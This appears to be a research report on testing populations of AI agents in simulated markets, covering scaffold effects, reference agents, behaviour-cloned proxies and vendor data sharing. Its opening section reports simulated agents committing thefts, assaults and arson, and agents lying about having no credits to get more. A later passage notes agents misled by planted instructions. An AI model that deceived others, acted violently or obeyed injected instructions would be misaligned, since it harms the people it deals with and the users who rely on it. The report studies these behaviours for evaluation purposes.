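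The table combines survival figures from the paper with crime totals from Emergence AI's *Emergence World* announcement. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
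| All four mixed | 3 | 352 |

The mixed town had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini. Three agents survived, fewer than the five expected from the results of the other four towns, which suggested that the Claude and Gemini agents would live and the rest would die. One of the Gemini agents, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal, although no Gemini agent had died in the all-Gemini town.

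Grok agents changed most, breaking the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions among themselves and 0.4 per cent in mixed groups. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04 per cent. Akkil and colleagues interpret these shifts as agents adopting the norms of those around them.

The evidence for that reading is thin. Claude's increase consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, which hardly supports the announcement's claim that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics". One Grok agent committed nine of that model's ten violations. Violation rates among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent, a more than tenfold difference between agents with the same model and neighbours. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad pattern held, but their detailed figures come from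 one run of each. The exact counts are also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the announcement gives 352.

The towns ranked differently when the researchers searched for lies. In the Claude town, which had no crimes, they confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits and claiming to have none when the ledger showed they had some. This was more than in any other town. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had no confirmed lies, though the same rate per agent would have produced three or four. A tester who counted only crimes would have missed the lies in the Claude town, and one who ran only that town might have expected Claude agents to lie in the mixed town too.

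The experiment is good evidence that combining the results of single-model runs does not show how a mixed population behaves. It is weaker evidence of how any vendor's actual product would behave in such a population, because all four models were their vendors' cheaper versions and ran in Emergence AI's own scaffold.

### How much the scaffold alone changes

Scaffolds can differ in almost everything that surrounds a model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, found that one scaffold offered its model no tools and another offered 35. Some scaffolds give the model the full history of a task, while others give it a condensed version. In some, the user drives each step instead of the model. Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by changing only the scaffold and keeping the model and tasks fixed.

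Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models and three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding a fact on the web or in a file. One scaffold was plain ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools, so not all of the difference comes from how each scaffold organised the work.

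Coding studies found smaller differences in success and larger ones in token use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report that changing the scaffold moved success rates by at most 8 points but changed tokens used per solved task by up to 40 times. How agents failed also depended more on the scaffold than on the model. Agents in one scaffold tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, whichever model they used. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

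A stand-in that negotiates exactly as well as vendor B's agent but takes twice as long could reverse the outcome of a simulated market where buyers take the first offer, because the slower agent would lose the sale. A test of the stand-in's success rate would not reveal this problem, and neither would a solo coding test, where a slow scaffold only makes the answer more expensive.

The scaffold affects bargaining directly too. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes AgenticPay, a set of negotiation tasks on which the same Qwen model scored 20.3 with a simple prompt and 24.5 with a scaffold that had it keep private notes on what the other side wanted. A more elaborate method that simulated the opponent added only another 1.4 points.

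Results for safety are mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored six models about 60,000 times on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the results by less than one point. A third scaffold, which cut each question into pieces for separate copies of the model, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, partly because the pieces often lost the multiple-choice options. Some effects on individual models were much larger and went in opposite directions. On the flattery test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

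Because a commercial scaffold's effect depends on the model and the task, a tester can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, such as subtracting 10 per cent from every measure of caution. A tester who guesses the wrong scaffold doesn't even know the direction of the error. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the related argument that a bare model's answers may not predict what it does inside a scaffold, but calls the question open.

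### Melting Pot's background populations

If every team writes its own stand-ins, their results can't be compared, because some teams' agents may bargain harder than others'. With reference agents, every tester uses the same numbered version, so an agent's score does not depend on who wrote its opponents.

DeepMind's Melting Pot is the best-developed precedent. It predates language-model agents and tests small neural networks that learn games by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem of a carmaker with a self-driving fleet. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, or whose cars they will meet, so its tests have to cover all these cases.

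Each test combines a game with a background population, a set of agents that DeepMind has already trained and will not change. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone takes time away from picking to clean the river. Developers can train their own agents on the game for as long as they like, but these agents first meet the background population in the test. Melting Pot began with more than 80 such tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has more than 250.

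The score is the average reward of the agents under test, ignoring everyone else's:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of tested agents in the game, and each r is the expected total reward of one of them. For contests, the organisers rescale the score so that different games are comparable. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a rescaled score above 1 is higher than the best baseline agent's, and a score below 0 is below the worst baseline agent's.

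In the electricity market, a test might place two of vendor A's agents among eight reference agents. If A's two families save $120 and $80 over a simulated year, the score is the average, 100. If the worst baseline agent saves $20 and the best saves $120, the rescaled score is (100 − 20) / (120 − 20), or 0.8. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the effect on the background population. If A's agents cut the other eight families' average saving from $90 to $70, A's score would still be 0.8, but the second measure would show the loss.

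The Concordia Contest borrowed its resident and visitor versions from Melting Pot. Melting Pot also has a third version with no background agents, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. For household agents, this version would test what happens if one vendor takes over the whole market.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Agents that cooperate well with others trained the same way may depend on everyone else cooperating too.

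### What a standard would have to fix

A Melting Pot background agent is a file of network weights that anyone can run again in ten years. A reference agent built on a language model has more parts, and a standard would have to specify each of them.

The first is the exact version of the model. Starace fixed model versions by date where possible, but could not do so for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because Google could change the model behind that name. Akkil and colleagues warn that vendors may retire the versions they used, and promise only to name the closest successor. An open-weight model avoids both problems because testers can keep a copy. Such a model need not be weak, since Kimi K3 competed against the leading commercial models in Vending-Bench Arena. However, an open-weight model may not make the same mistakes at the same time as the models in real products. As the correlation calculation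 showed, this can make a market look too calm.

The scaffold is software, so a standard can include it in full. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scores from different models are comparable only if researchers disclose the scaffold, and suggests using one locked scaffold for all models as one way to make comparisons fair. A reference agent would need a locked scaffold and a fixed delay before each reply, since speed can decide who makes a sale.

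Instructions have to be exact down to the units. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models changed how much they cooperated in a repeated game when the only change was to multiply every reward by a constant, which should make no difference to a rational player. Cooperation also varied with the language of the game. When every reward was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. A household agent with a limit of "30 cents" might therefore bargain differently from one with a limit of "0.30 dollars".

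The order in which options appear also matters. In one game from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), two players had to choose the same option without communicating. Models managed this 85 per cent of the time, but did 10.5 points worse on average when the researchers shuffled the options. If a test lists the retailers in the same order for every agent, some of the apparent agreement among agents will come from that order. Other settings seem to matter less. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved the score by less than half a point in the AgenticPay negotiations.

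A reference agent's memory needs a fixed starting point and a rule about what carries over. Magentic Marketplace gave its agents no chance to learn from earlier purchases. The agents in Emergence World kept diaries and records of their friendships, and small differences on the first day grew into large ones by the second week. A standard could supply a saved memory, perhaps of a year with the same electricity retailer, and require testers to restore it before every run.

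Finally, the reference agents need users. A published set of households, each with a budget, a tariff and a few awkward habits, would let two testers simulate the same town. The set would also have to specify how many households share preferences, because that affects how many switch at once.

No single choice of model, scaffold and instructions will resemble every product on the market, so a set of reference agents is safer than one. Combining three models, three scaffolds and three sets of instructions would make 27 agents. If vendor A's agent behaves much the same against all 27, its result doesn't depend on which of them the vendor chose. If it does well against 20 and loses badly to seven, the vendor knows which kinds of counterparty to investigate.

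### The price of comparability

Fixing all these parts makes results comparable and also makes them less like the market, a weakness that the grid engineers' generic models share.

Vendors can also tune their agents to a published set of opponents. If the reference agents accept the first offer, as the agents in Magentic Marketplace did, a retailer can get a high score by replying instantly with a mediocre price. Its agent would fail against a real shopper that waits for three quotes. Melting Pot prevents this by keeping the background population out of training, but a vendor that wants to test its agent on its own computers needs a copy of the opponents. An organiser could publish most of the set and keep a few agents secret for official tests, much as the Concordia Contest ranked entrants on new scenarios.

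A fixed opponent also goes out of date, and language models change quickly enough for this to matter within a year. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, a reference agent built on Opus 4.6 would usually have fought or never settled, while one built on Mythos 5 would nearly always have made peace. A vendor that tested only against the older agent could have spent months preparing for fights that had become rare. The organiser can release a new set of reference agents each year and run the same baseline agent against the old and new sets to compare their difficulty. Old sets would still be useful for measuring a vendor's progress, but not for forecasting a market.

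A reference agent that depends on a rented model can change without a new version number. Testers can watch for this by repeating the same sessions at intervals. If an agent accepted the first offer in 60 per cent of 200 sessions in March and 75 per cent of 200 in June, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference is more than three times its standard error. Smaller changes take more sessions to detect. A tester would need about 1,500 each time to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a shift from 60 to 65 per cent. A shift of that size could matter a great deal in a market close to a tipping point.

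The hardest gap to close is between a home-made scaffold and a commercial one. Researchers tend to write simple scaffolds that others can understand and reproduce, while a vendor may spend years adding rules, checks and special cases to a product and has no reason to publish them. A reference agent cannot reproduce these unpublished details, but testers can measure some of the difference they make. They could subscribe to vendor B's product, if its terms allow, and put it through the same 100 negotiations as the reference agent. If the reference agent takes the first offer 80 times and the product takes it 30 times, using the reference agent in place of B's agents could produce a wrong forecast of who wins the sale.

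## Proxy agents fitted to observed behaviour

When a reference agent behaves too differently from vendor B's product, a tester can fit a proxy agent to records of the product's behaviour. The proxy should match the product more closely than the reference agent does, and it can be far cheaper to run than the product itself. Schmidt Sciences says research is needed on small models that act as "faithful proxies for frontier agents", because they would let simulations include many more agents without reducing them to crude rules.

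### From records to a tested proxy

To make a proxy for vendor B's household agent, a tester starts with records of the situations the agent faced and what it did. One record might show that a family was paying 30 cents a unit, a rival retailer offered 27 cents, 40 households had already switched, and the agent asked for a quote. The records may come from vendor B's logs or from sessions that the tester runs with the product, if vendor B's terms allow outsiders to train software on its output.

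The tester sets aside some records of the agent's behaviour and fits a program to the rest, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the actions the agent took. This is called behaviour cloning. If all 300 of vendor B's agents responded to the same price cut, fitting the proxy to 200 of them and testing it on the other 100 would show only that it can reproduce responses to a price cut it has already seen. Setting aside all the records from some price cuts is a harder and more useful test, because the proxy then has to predict responses to price cuts it hasn't seen.

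The tester then measures how well the proxy predicts the actions in the records set aside. Finally, the tester runs the proxy in a simulated market, where its own earlier actions and the other agents' reactions determine what it faces next, and compares the market's results with those of the real agents.

Proxies differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Proxy | What it receives | What it returns | A question it suits |
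|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | The same messages and prices as the real agent | Messages and actions | Can the agents agree on a group discount? |
| Response rule | A few numbers, such as the saving on offer | The probability of each action | How many households switch within the hour? |
| Payoff table | The types of the agents that meet | Average earnings | Which agent will households adopt? |

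### Small models trained on a larger agent's outputs

Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared five proxies trained on the same records. In each record, one agent tried to change another's opinion, and a large language model decided whether the listener ended up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The proxies ranged from a simple regression to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters.

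On the claim that AI will cause mass unemployment, all five predicted individual decisions about equally well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But their predictions of the share of listeners who changed their minds were off by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

Such a gap is possible because individual mistakes can cancel out or add up. Suppose 30 of 100 households switch. One proxy misses 10 of them and wrongly predicts that 10 others will switch, so it gets 80 households right and still predicts a total of 30. Another misses 20 and makes no other mistakes, so it also gets 80 right but predicts only 10 switches. Guan and colleagues saw a similar effect while training a single proxy. Between two saved versions, its score for individual decisions fell from 0.843 to 0.835, while its error in the share of changed minds fell from 7.1 points to 2.5.

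Guan and colleagues also tested proxies in a network of 10,000 agents, replacing none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and then all of the agents. Each opinion rose and fell in nearly the same way every time. This is better evidence than a score for individual decisions because it includes the agents' effects on one another. They later simulated a billion agents, a scale at which checking the proxies against the original model would be impractical.

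In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a proxy for the 200 agents in TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. The original agents run on a DeepSeek model, and each one reads news, writes an analysis and decides whether to buy or sell. One run of 102 trading days took 203,100 calls to the model. The proxy is a small network, which the researchers trained on that single run in under half an hour using a consumer graphics card. It represents each text the agents wrote as a list of 1,024 numbers, which preserves some of the meaning, but it writes no text itself. Repeating the 102 days with the proxy takes about two minutes, compared with 93 minutes for the original.

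On ten days held back from training, the proxy chose the same side of the trade as the real agent 83 per cent of the time when it received the real agent's written analysis at every step, and 78 per cent when it had to rely on its own earlier outputs. Both figures give buying and selling equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

The real agents didn't always repeat their own choices. Niu and colleagues reran them 20 times in each of 1,998 recorded situations. When the agents wrote a fresh analysis for each run, they repeated their recorded choice 79 per cent of the time. The proxy, also working from its own analysis, matched the recorded choice 73 per cent of the time. A tester who judged the proxy against 100 per cent rather than 79 would underrate it.

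A proxy can match an agent more often than the agent matches itself and still be a bad substitute. Suppose vendor B's agent switches 80 per cent of the time when given the same situation repeatedly. Two runs of the agent then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, while a proxy that always switches matches the agent 80 per cent of the time. But if every simulated household used that proxy, all of them would switch instead of four in five.

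Niu and colleagues also measured how often extreme price movements occurred in the whole market, on a scale where a bell curve scores zero. The real agents' market scored 0.90 and the proxy's 0.68. When the proxy drew the size and price of its orders at random, the score dropped to 0.12, perhaps because independent draws average out. Another version of the proxy matched the agents' first decisions of the day more closely, but its market scored 2.42. Most of the 102 days in this comparison came from the training data, and the proxies traded only about a sixth as much as the agents. Even the closest score is therefore weak evidence that the proxy would reproduce a new crisis.

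### Response rules with a few parameters

A response rule reduces an agent to a formula. For vendor B's agent, it might be

probability of switching = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3 + 0.2s + 4q))

where s is the saving in per cent and q is the share of households that have already switched. With a saving of 10 per cent and no switches yet, the probability is 27 per cent. Once 30 per cent of households have switched, it rises to 55 per cent. The tester estimates the three numbers in the formula from the records and can then simulate a million households on a laptop.

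Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, fitted a rule with 12 parameters to the decisions of DeepSeek agents playing households in EconAgent, a simulated economy. Each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost 44 cents. The original EconAgent study reported a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation. A rule fitted to agents that reasoned before answering gave about −0.67, but without the reasoning step the correlation was −0.43. Rules fitted to two related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. A fitted rule therefore describes one model with one set of instructions, and a tester can't assume that it fits other models or instructions.

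A simulation can reproduce a published result even if its agents behave unrealistically. EconAgent also reproduces the link between unemployment and economic output, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin replaced the households' decisions about work with coin flips and got −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Running a simulation with random agents first is an easy way to find out which of its results depend on how the agents behave.

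Replacing everyone with an average agent can also cause an error that adding more agents won't remove. Suppose each household's agent switches only for a yearly saving of more than $120, and half the agents estimate the saving at $60 and half at $140. Half would switch, but an average agent would estimate $100 and never switch, whether the town had 100 households or a million. Itkin found this kind of error in the DeepSeek agents' decisions about work. Another lasting error occurs when a whole group of agents shares a misreading, such as a wrong price on a comparison site, much as it does when their choices are correlated. Having more groups reduces this error.

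Predicting each agent more accurately doesn't always improve forecasts of the group. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested this on 9,455 recorded discussions, each among 32 agents. Adding neighbours' opinions to the rule for predicting an agent's next opinion improved those predictions in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion on new questions, but the gain was too uncertain to confirm when the network was also new. Adding past opinions improved predictions of individual agents but did not clearly improve forecasts of the group.

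In one setting that used a Llama model, the extra information about neighbours improved predictions of individuals but made the group forecast worse. The average group error rose from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale where opinions run from −1 to 1. A rule that ignored the other agents was worst at predicting individuals but had a group error of only 0.17. Itkin chose this case for closer study because the reversal was so clear, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

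A tester may have only a few sessions with a new product. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a predictor on bargaining and price negotiations among 13 leading models, then tested it on 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition. The students all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but wrote their own scaffolds, which the predictor could not see. The predictor combined the offers so far with the internal state of a small language model that had read the conversation.

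Before seeing any of an agent's games, the predictor scored 0.67 at telling which bargaining offers that agent would accept, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After seeing 16 games, it scored 0.83. When the agents had to split $10,000, its typical error in predicting the next offer was $473. Gemini scored 0.77 when given the same 16 games and asked what the agent would do next.

These results are encouraging because the predictor learned from differences between models and still handled differences between scaffolds. But Shapira and colleagues predicted one move at a time in real games, and did not have the predictor play a whole game in an agent's place, where its earlier mistakes would affect the rest of the game.

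### How errors build up over many steps

A proxy that is right 99 times in 100 can still go badly wrong over a long interaction, because each mistake can lead to situations that the real agent would never have faced. The proxy was not fitted to those situations, so more mistakes are likely to follow. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. If ε is the chance of a mistake in the situations the real agent meets, T is the number of steps, and each step can cost at most 1, then

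extra cost ≤ T² × ε

With an error of 0.01, the limit is 10² × 0.01 = 1 over 10 steps and 50² × 0.01 = 25 over 50 steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the growth with a proxy that never recovers from its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the proxy then gets that step and every later one wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives the middle column of the table.

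| Steps | Expected mistakes if each one is isolated | Expected mistakes if the proxy never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |

The closest column depends on the task. A household agent that misses a price cut can notice it five minutes later, but one that wrongly signs a 12-month contract changes the conditions it faces for the next year.

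*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the guaranteed error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to its square, if the tester fits the proxy by the probability it gives to the agent's actual choices and if some setting of the proxy would reproduce the agent exactly. This holds in general only for agents that always act the same way in the same situation. The guaranteed error can still grow with the square for agents that act partly at random, as language models do. A rule with 12 parameters is also unlikely to meet the condition of reproducing a commercial agent exactly.

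Studies of distilled agents confirm that errors build up. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that small agents drifted steadily further from the larger model during a task, even after longer training. *TCOD* (2026) found the same pattern and traced it to the small agent's own actions, which become part of the history it reads at the next turn.

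The actual number of mistakes can still be far below the limit. In the TwinMarket test, the proxy made five decisions a day and got about 17 per cent wrong when it received the agent's own analysis. When it used its own outputs instead, it made about one mistake a day, compared with a limit of about four. However, five steps is a short test, and the proxy restarted from the recorded data each morning.

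Testers can reduce the drift by training a proxy on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed running the proxy, querying the real agent for the action it would take in each situation the proxy reached, adding the answers to the records, refitting the proxy, and repeating. If the real agent could recover quickly from the proxy's mistakes, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Old logs aren't enough for this method because testers must be able to query the real agent, but a sealed agent would be enough if it accepts those queries.

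*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tested a similar idea on language-model agents. The researchers started four versions of a small agent from task histories that already contained errors. The version trained on its own mistakes and a larger model's corrections recovered most often. Niu and colleagues had no corrections from the real agents, but they sometimes replaced the recorded history with the proxy's own outputs during training. Without this step, the proxy's accuracy on its own outputs fell from 78 to 72 per cent.

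In a population, feedback between agents can amplify these mistakes further. Suppose the proxies' errors add one wrong switch to the total at every step. After 50 steps, the total is 50 if earlier errors persist without growing, and 209 if feedback amplifies them by 5 per cent a step.

### Tables of average payoffs

The coarsest kind of proxy records only the results of agents' behaviour. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, a tester runs each combination of agent types many times, puts the average earnings in a table, and analyses the table as a game. Suppose households can choose between a cautious bargaining agent and an aggressive one, and the agents earn the following amounts when they meet.

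| | Against a cautious agent | Against an aggressive agent |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious agent earns | 3 | 1 |
| An aggressive agent earns | 4 | 0 |

If a share x of the agents is aggressive and they meet at random, a cautious agent earns 3(1 − x) + x = 3 − 2x on average, and an aggressive one earns 4(1 − x) = 4 − 4x. The two are equal when x is 0.5. Aggressive agents earn more than cautious ones below that share and less above it. Households therefore have a reason to switch to whichever type earns more, which makes 50 per cent the stable share of aggressive agents.

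Now suppose the tester wrongly measures the 4 as 3.2. The equation becomes 3 − 2x = 3.2 − 3.2x, and the predicted share falls to about 17 per cent. An error of one-fifth in one entry cuts the forecast by two-thirds because the forecast depends on how much more than 3 an aggressive agent earns against a cautious one, and the error shrinks that advantage from 1 to 0.2.

Chance alone could cause an error of this size. If earnings per session have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 40 sessions will usually fall within about 0.6 of the true value of 4, which gives predicted shares from 28 to 62 per cent. With 400 sessions, the range narrows to 45 to 54 per cent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) used 40 runs for each pair of language-model pricing strategies. Against one opponent, all six strategies earned either 0.22 or 0.23, so the choice of best reply depended on a difference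 of 0.01.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, points out that filling in the whole table takes time proportional to the number of combinations. Cross-play faces the same obstacle with larger groups.

Researchers already use such tables to study which language-model agents would spread. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measured what three types of agent earned against one another, then let each type's share grow when it earned more than the average. In one game, a single type came to dominate from almost any starting mix. In *CoopEval* (2026), players choose only which language model will play for them.

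*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) also subtracts the cost of running the model. In the example above, if an aggressive agent costs 0.5 more per session than a cautious one, its stable share falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

A payoff table suits questions about which agents people will adopt over months. It can't show how many households will switch retailers within an hour, because it contains no prices or timing. It also assumes that an agent's earnings depend only on the type it meets, which would be wrong if cautious agents became tougher after meeting enough aggressive ones.

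### What the records leave out

Fitting a proxy to records can miss behaviour that is rare for one agent but common in a population. Suppose that in one decision out of 1,000, vendor B's agent cancels a contract before it has a replacement. A set of 500 recorded decisions has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example. But 300 such agents, each making 12 decisions per simulated hour, would do it three or four times an hour on average. The tester would need to record about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of capturing it at least once.

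Records can also be too uniform for a proxy to learn anything from them. In one of Itkin's experiments on opinions, nine of the 23 model-question pairs each produced the same answer throughout the training data, so the fitted rule could only repeat that answer, whatever the neighbours' opinions were. Vendor B's records from a month without price changes would have the same weakness.

A proxy's response to new situations may be wrong even if it looks sensible. If the tester fitted the switching formula to price cuts of between 5 and 15 per cent, it might predict that a cut of 30 per cent would make 95 per cent of households switch even when no others had. The real agent might instead flag the offer as a possible fraud and check with its owner before switching. A formula that receives only numbers also can't be misled by planted instructions, as some agents in Microsoft's marketplace were.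 A small language model could read those instructions, but it might follow some that the larger model would resist, or the reverse.

Using one proxy for all of vendor B's households can also erase differences between families. *GenWorld* (2026), which uses distillation to simulate more than 200,000 city residents, notes this loss in earlier work where many agents shared a single model. If each family's instructions are available, the tester can reduce the loss by including them in the proxy's inputs.

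Finally, a proxy doesn't change when vendor B updates its agent. As with reference agents, the tester can watch for changes by repeating situations at intervals. Niu and colleagues did this with 128 situations because DeepSeek doesn't let customers stay on a fixed version of its model. After four days, the agents' agreement with their recorded choices had moved by less than half a percentage point, well within what chance could produce. The shift might be much larger after a major update.

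### Checks before relying on a proxy

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the question. If the retailer wants to know the average number of switches after an ordinary price cut, the proxy should predict the total for several cuts that the tester kept out of the fitting. It should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that the same share of households will switch as last time.

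To estimate the risk of more than 500 switches, the tester also has to compare how much the totals vary. Itkin shows mathematically that the mismatch between proxies and agents has one part for each agent and another for any dependence among their simultaneous choices that the proxies' inputs don't explain. A simulation that draws each proxy's action separately leaves out that dependence, so its totals vary too little, as they did when weighted coins replaced the agents.

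For questions about feedback, the most convincing check is to repeat Guan and colleagues' replacement test with vendor B's product. The tester could run a town of 50 households with real agents, replace a quarter of them at a time with proxies, and look for changes in the average, the spread and the speed of switching. Some runs should put the town close to a tipping point, where using proxies distorts the results most. If the proxies pass in a small town, there is still some doubt about whether they would pass in a large one, where agents may have more connections or see many more switches.

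Matching the group's results is not enough if the tester plans to change the market's rules, because errors in individual proxies that cancel out under the old rules may not cancel out under the new ones. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine language models with humans in a repeated game on the same networks, and found that similar group cooperation could hide differences in individual behaviour.

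For a proxy that uses tools, the tester should also compare how it and vendor B's agent carry out tasks. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) does this by separating the actions that a task requires from optional habits, such as trying every available tool. Agreement on optional habits is better evidence of a close match than agreement on required actions, since any agent that books a meter reading, for example, has to call the booking service.

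A proxy that passes the checks on averages and feedback can be useful well before anyone trusts its exact forecasts. The retailer could use it to simulate 10,000 price cuts overnight, pick the ten that cause the most trouble in simulation, and ask the vendors to run their real agents on those. It should also send the vendors a few cuts chosen at random, in case the proxies missed a problem.

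## Sharing data about agents and their users

Stand-ins and proxies both improve when vendors share more of what they know about their agents. A vendor can share only some of this information. The table lists it from least to most revealing.

| What a vendor could share | What it adds to a simulation | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of its agents | The model family, the tools, and when the agent asks permission | Design choices that rivals could copy |
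| Usage totals | How many agents of each kind there are, and what they do | Market share |
| Incident reports | Rare failures to look for, and real events to reproduce | Faults, and liability for them |
| Interaction records | How agents behave and which ones affect which others | Bargaining tactics and customers' dealings |
| Users' instructions and preferences | Realistic households | Private lives |

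The order is approximate, since an incident report that quotes a customer's messages can reveal more than a thousand anonymous transactions. A vendor can also keep instructions and preferences to itself while its agents run, as in the regulator's test of the 1,000 household agents.

### What developers publish about their agents

Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers to fill in 45 fields about each one. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these empty fields, 135 were about safety. Overall, 56 per cent of the safety fields were empty, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results, and only four agents had a safety document that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but sent substantive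 comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Even a short description of how an agent behaves can change a forecast. ChatGPT Agent asks its user for approval before a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, proceeds without asking. Suppose 150 of vendor A's 500 household agents decide to switch after the price cut. If they have to ask first, and 40 per cent of families approve within the hour, only 60 households switch in that hour instead of 150.

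But the index is too brief to build an agent from. The completed fields average 14 words, which is enough to name a model family but not to describe how a scaffold compares two tariffs. The index also leaves out specialised agents, such as one that only manages electricity contracts. Its information stops at the end of 2025.

### Counting agents and their uses

A description of an agent doesn't show how many people use it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) found 177,436 agent tools in public collections and used downloads as a rough measure of use. The tools were on 19,388 servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in the last 13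 months of that period.

Public tools can give early warning of what agents will do. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. An energy regulator could similarly watch for tools that switch electricity contracts.

Downloads are a poor guide to the size of a population, though. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. A download records an installation, so a tool that runs a million times on one computer may add only one download, while a test machine that reinstalls it every night adds 365 a year. The figures also miss the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein thinks download figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

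Vendors have much better data, and some publish summaries of it. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, which lets its staff study conversations without reading them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops any group that contains conversations from too few people. For example, an analyst might learn that 4 per cent of conversations are about household bills without learning what any family pays.

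Usage studies can differ widely in their results because they cover different products and count different things. In Stein's comparison, computing and mathematical work made up 92 per cent of tool downloads, 58 per cent of the text processed by OpenRouter (a service that gives developers access to many companies' models), 36 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai and 30 per cent of queries to Comet. A tester who based a simulated population on only one of these measures could get its make-up badly wrong.

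The electricity retailer could not get the split of 500, 300 and 200 agents from any of the studies, but the vendors could supply it by reporting one number each. If they also reported the share of their agents that check prices only once a day, the retailer could work out how many agents are able to respond within the hour.

### Gaps in incident reporting

Testers can learn from incident reports about failures they would not have thought to simulate, and can use the reports to check a simulation. If real agents once followed a falling price from retailer to retailer, a simulation with similar agents and prices should be able to reproduce this behavior. Schmidt Sciences is seeking methods that use data from real deployments to design test environments and to determine when test results apply outside the laboratory.

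There is little public information about incidents involving agents. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for only eight of the 30 agents they studied. The other 22 may be safer, or nobody may have looked at them closely. Eighteen of the 30 agents have programmes that invite outsiders to report security flaws, which will tend to make those agents' records look worse.

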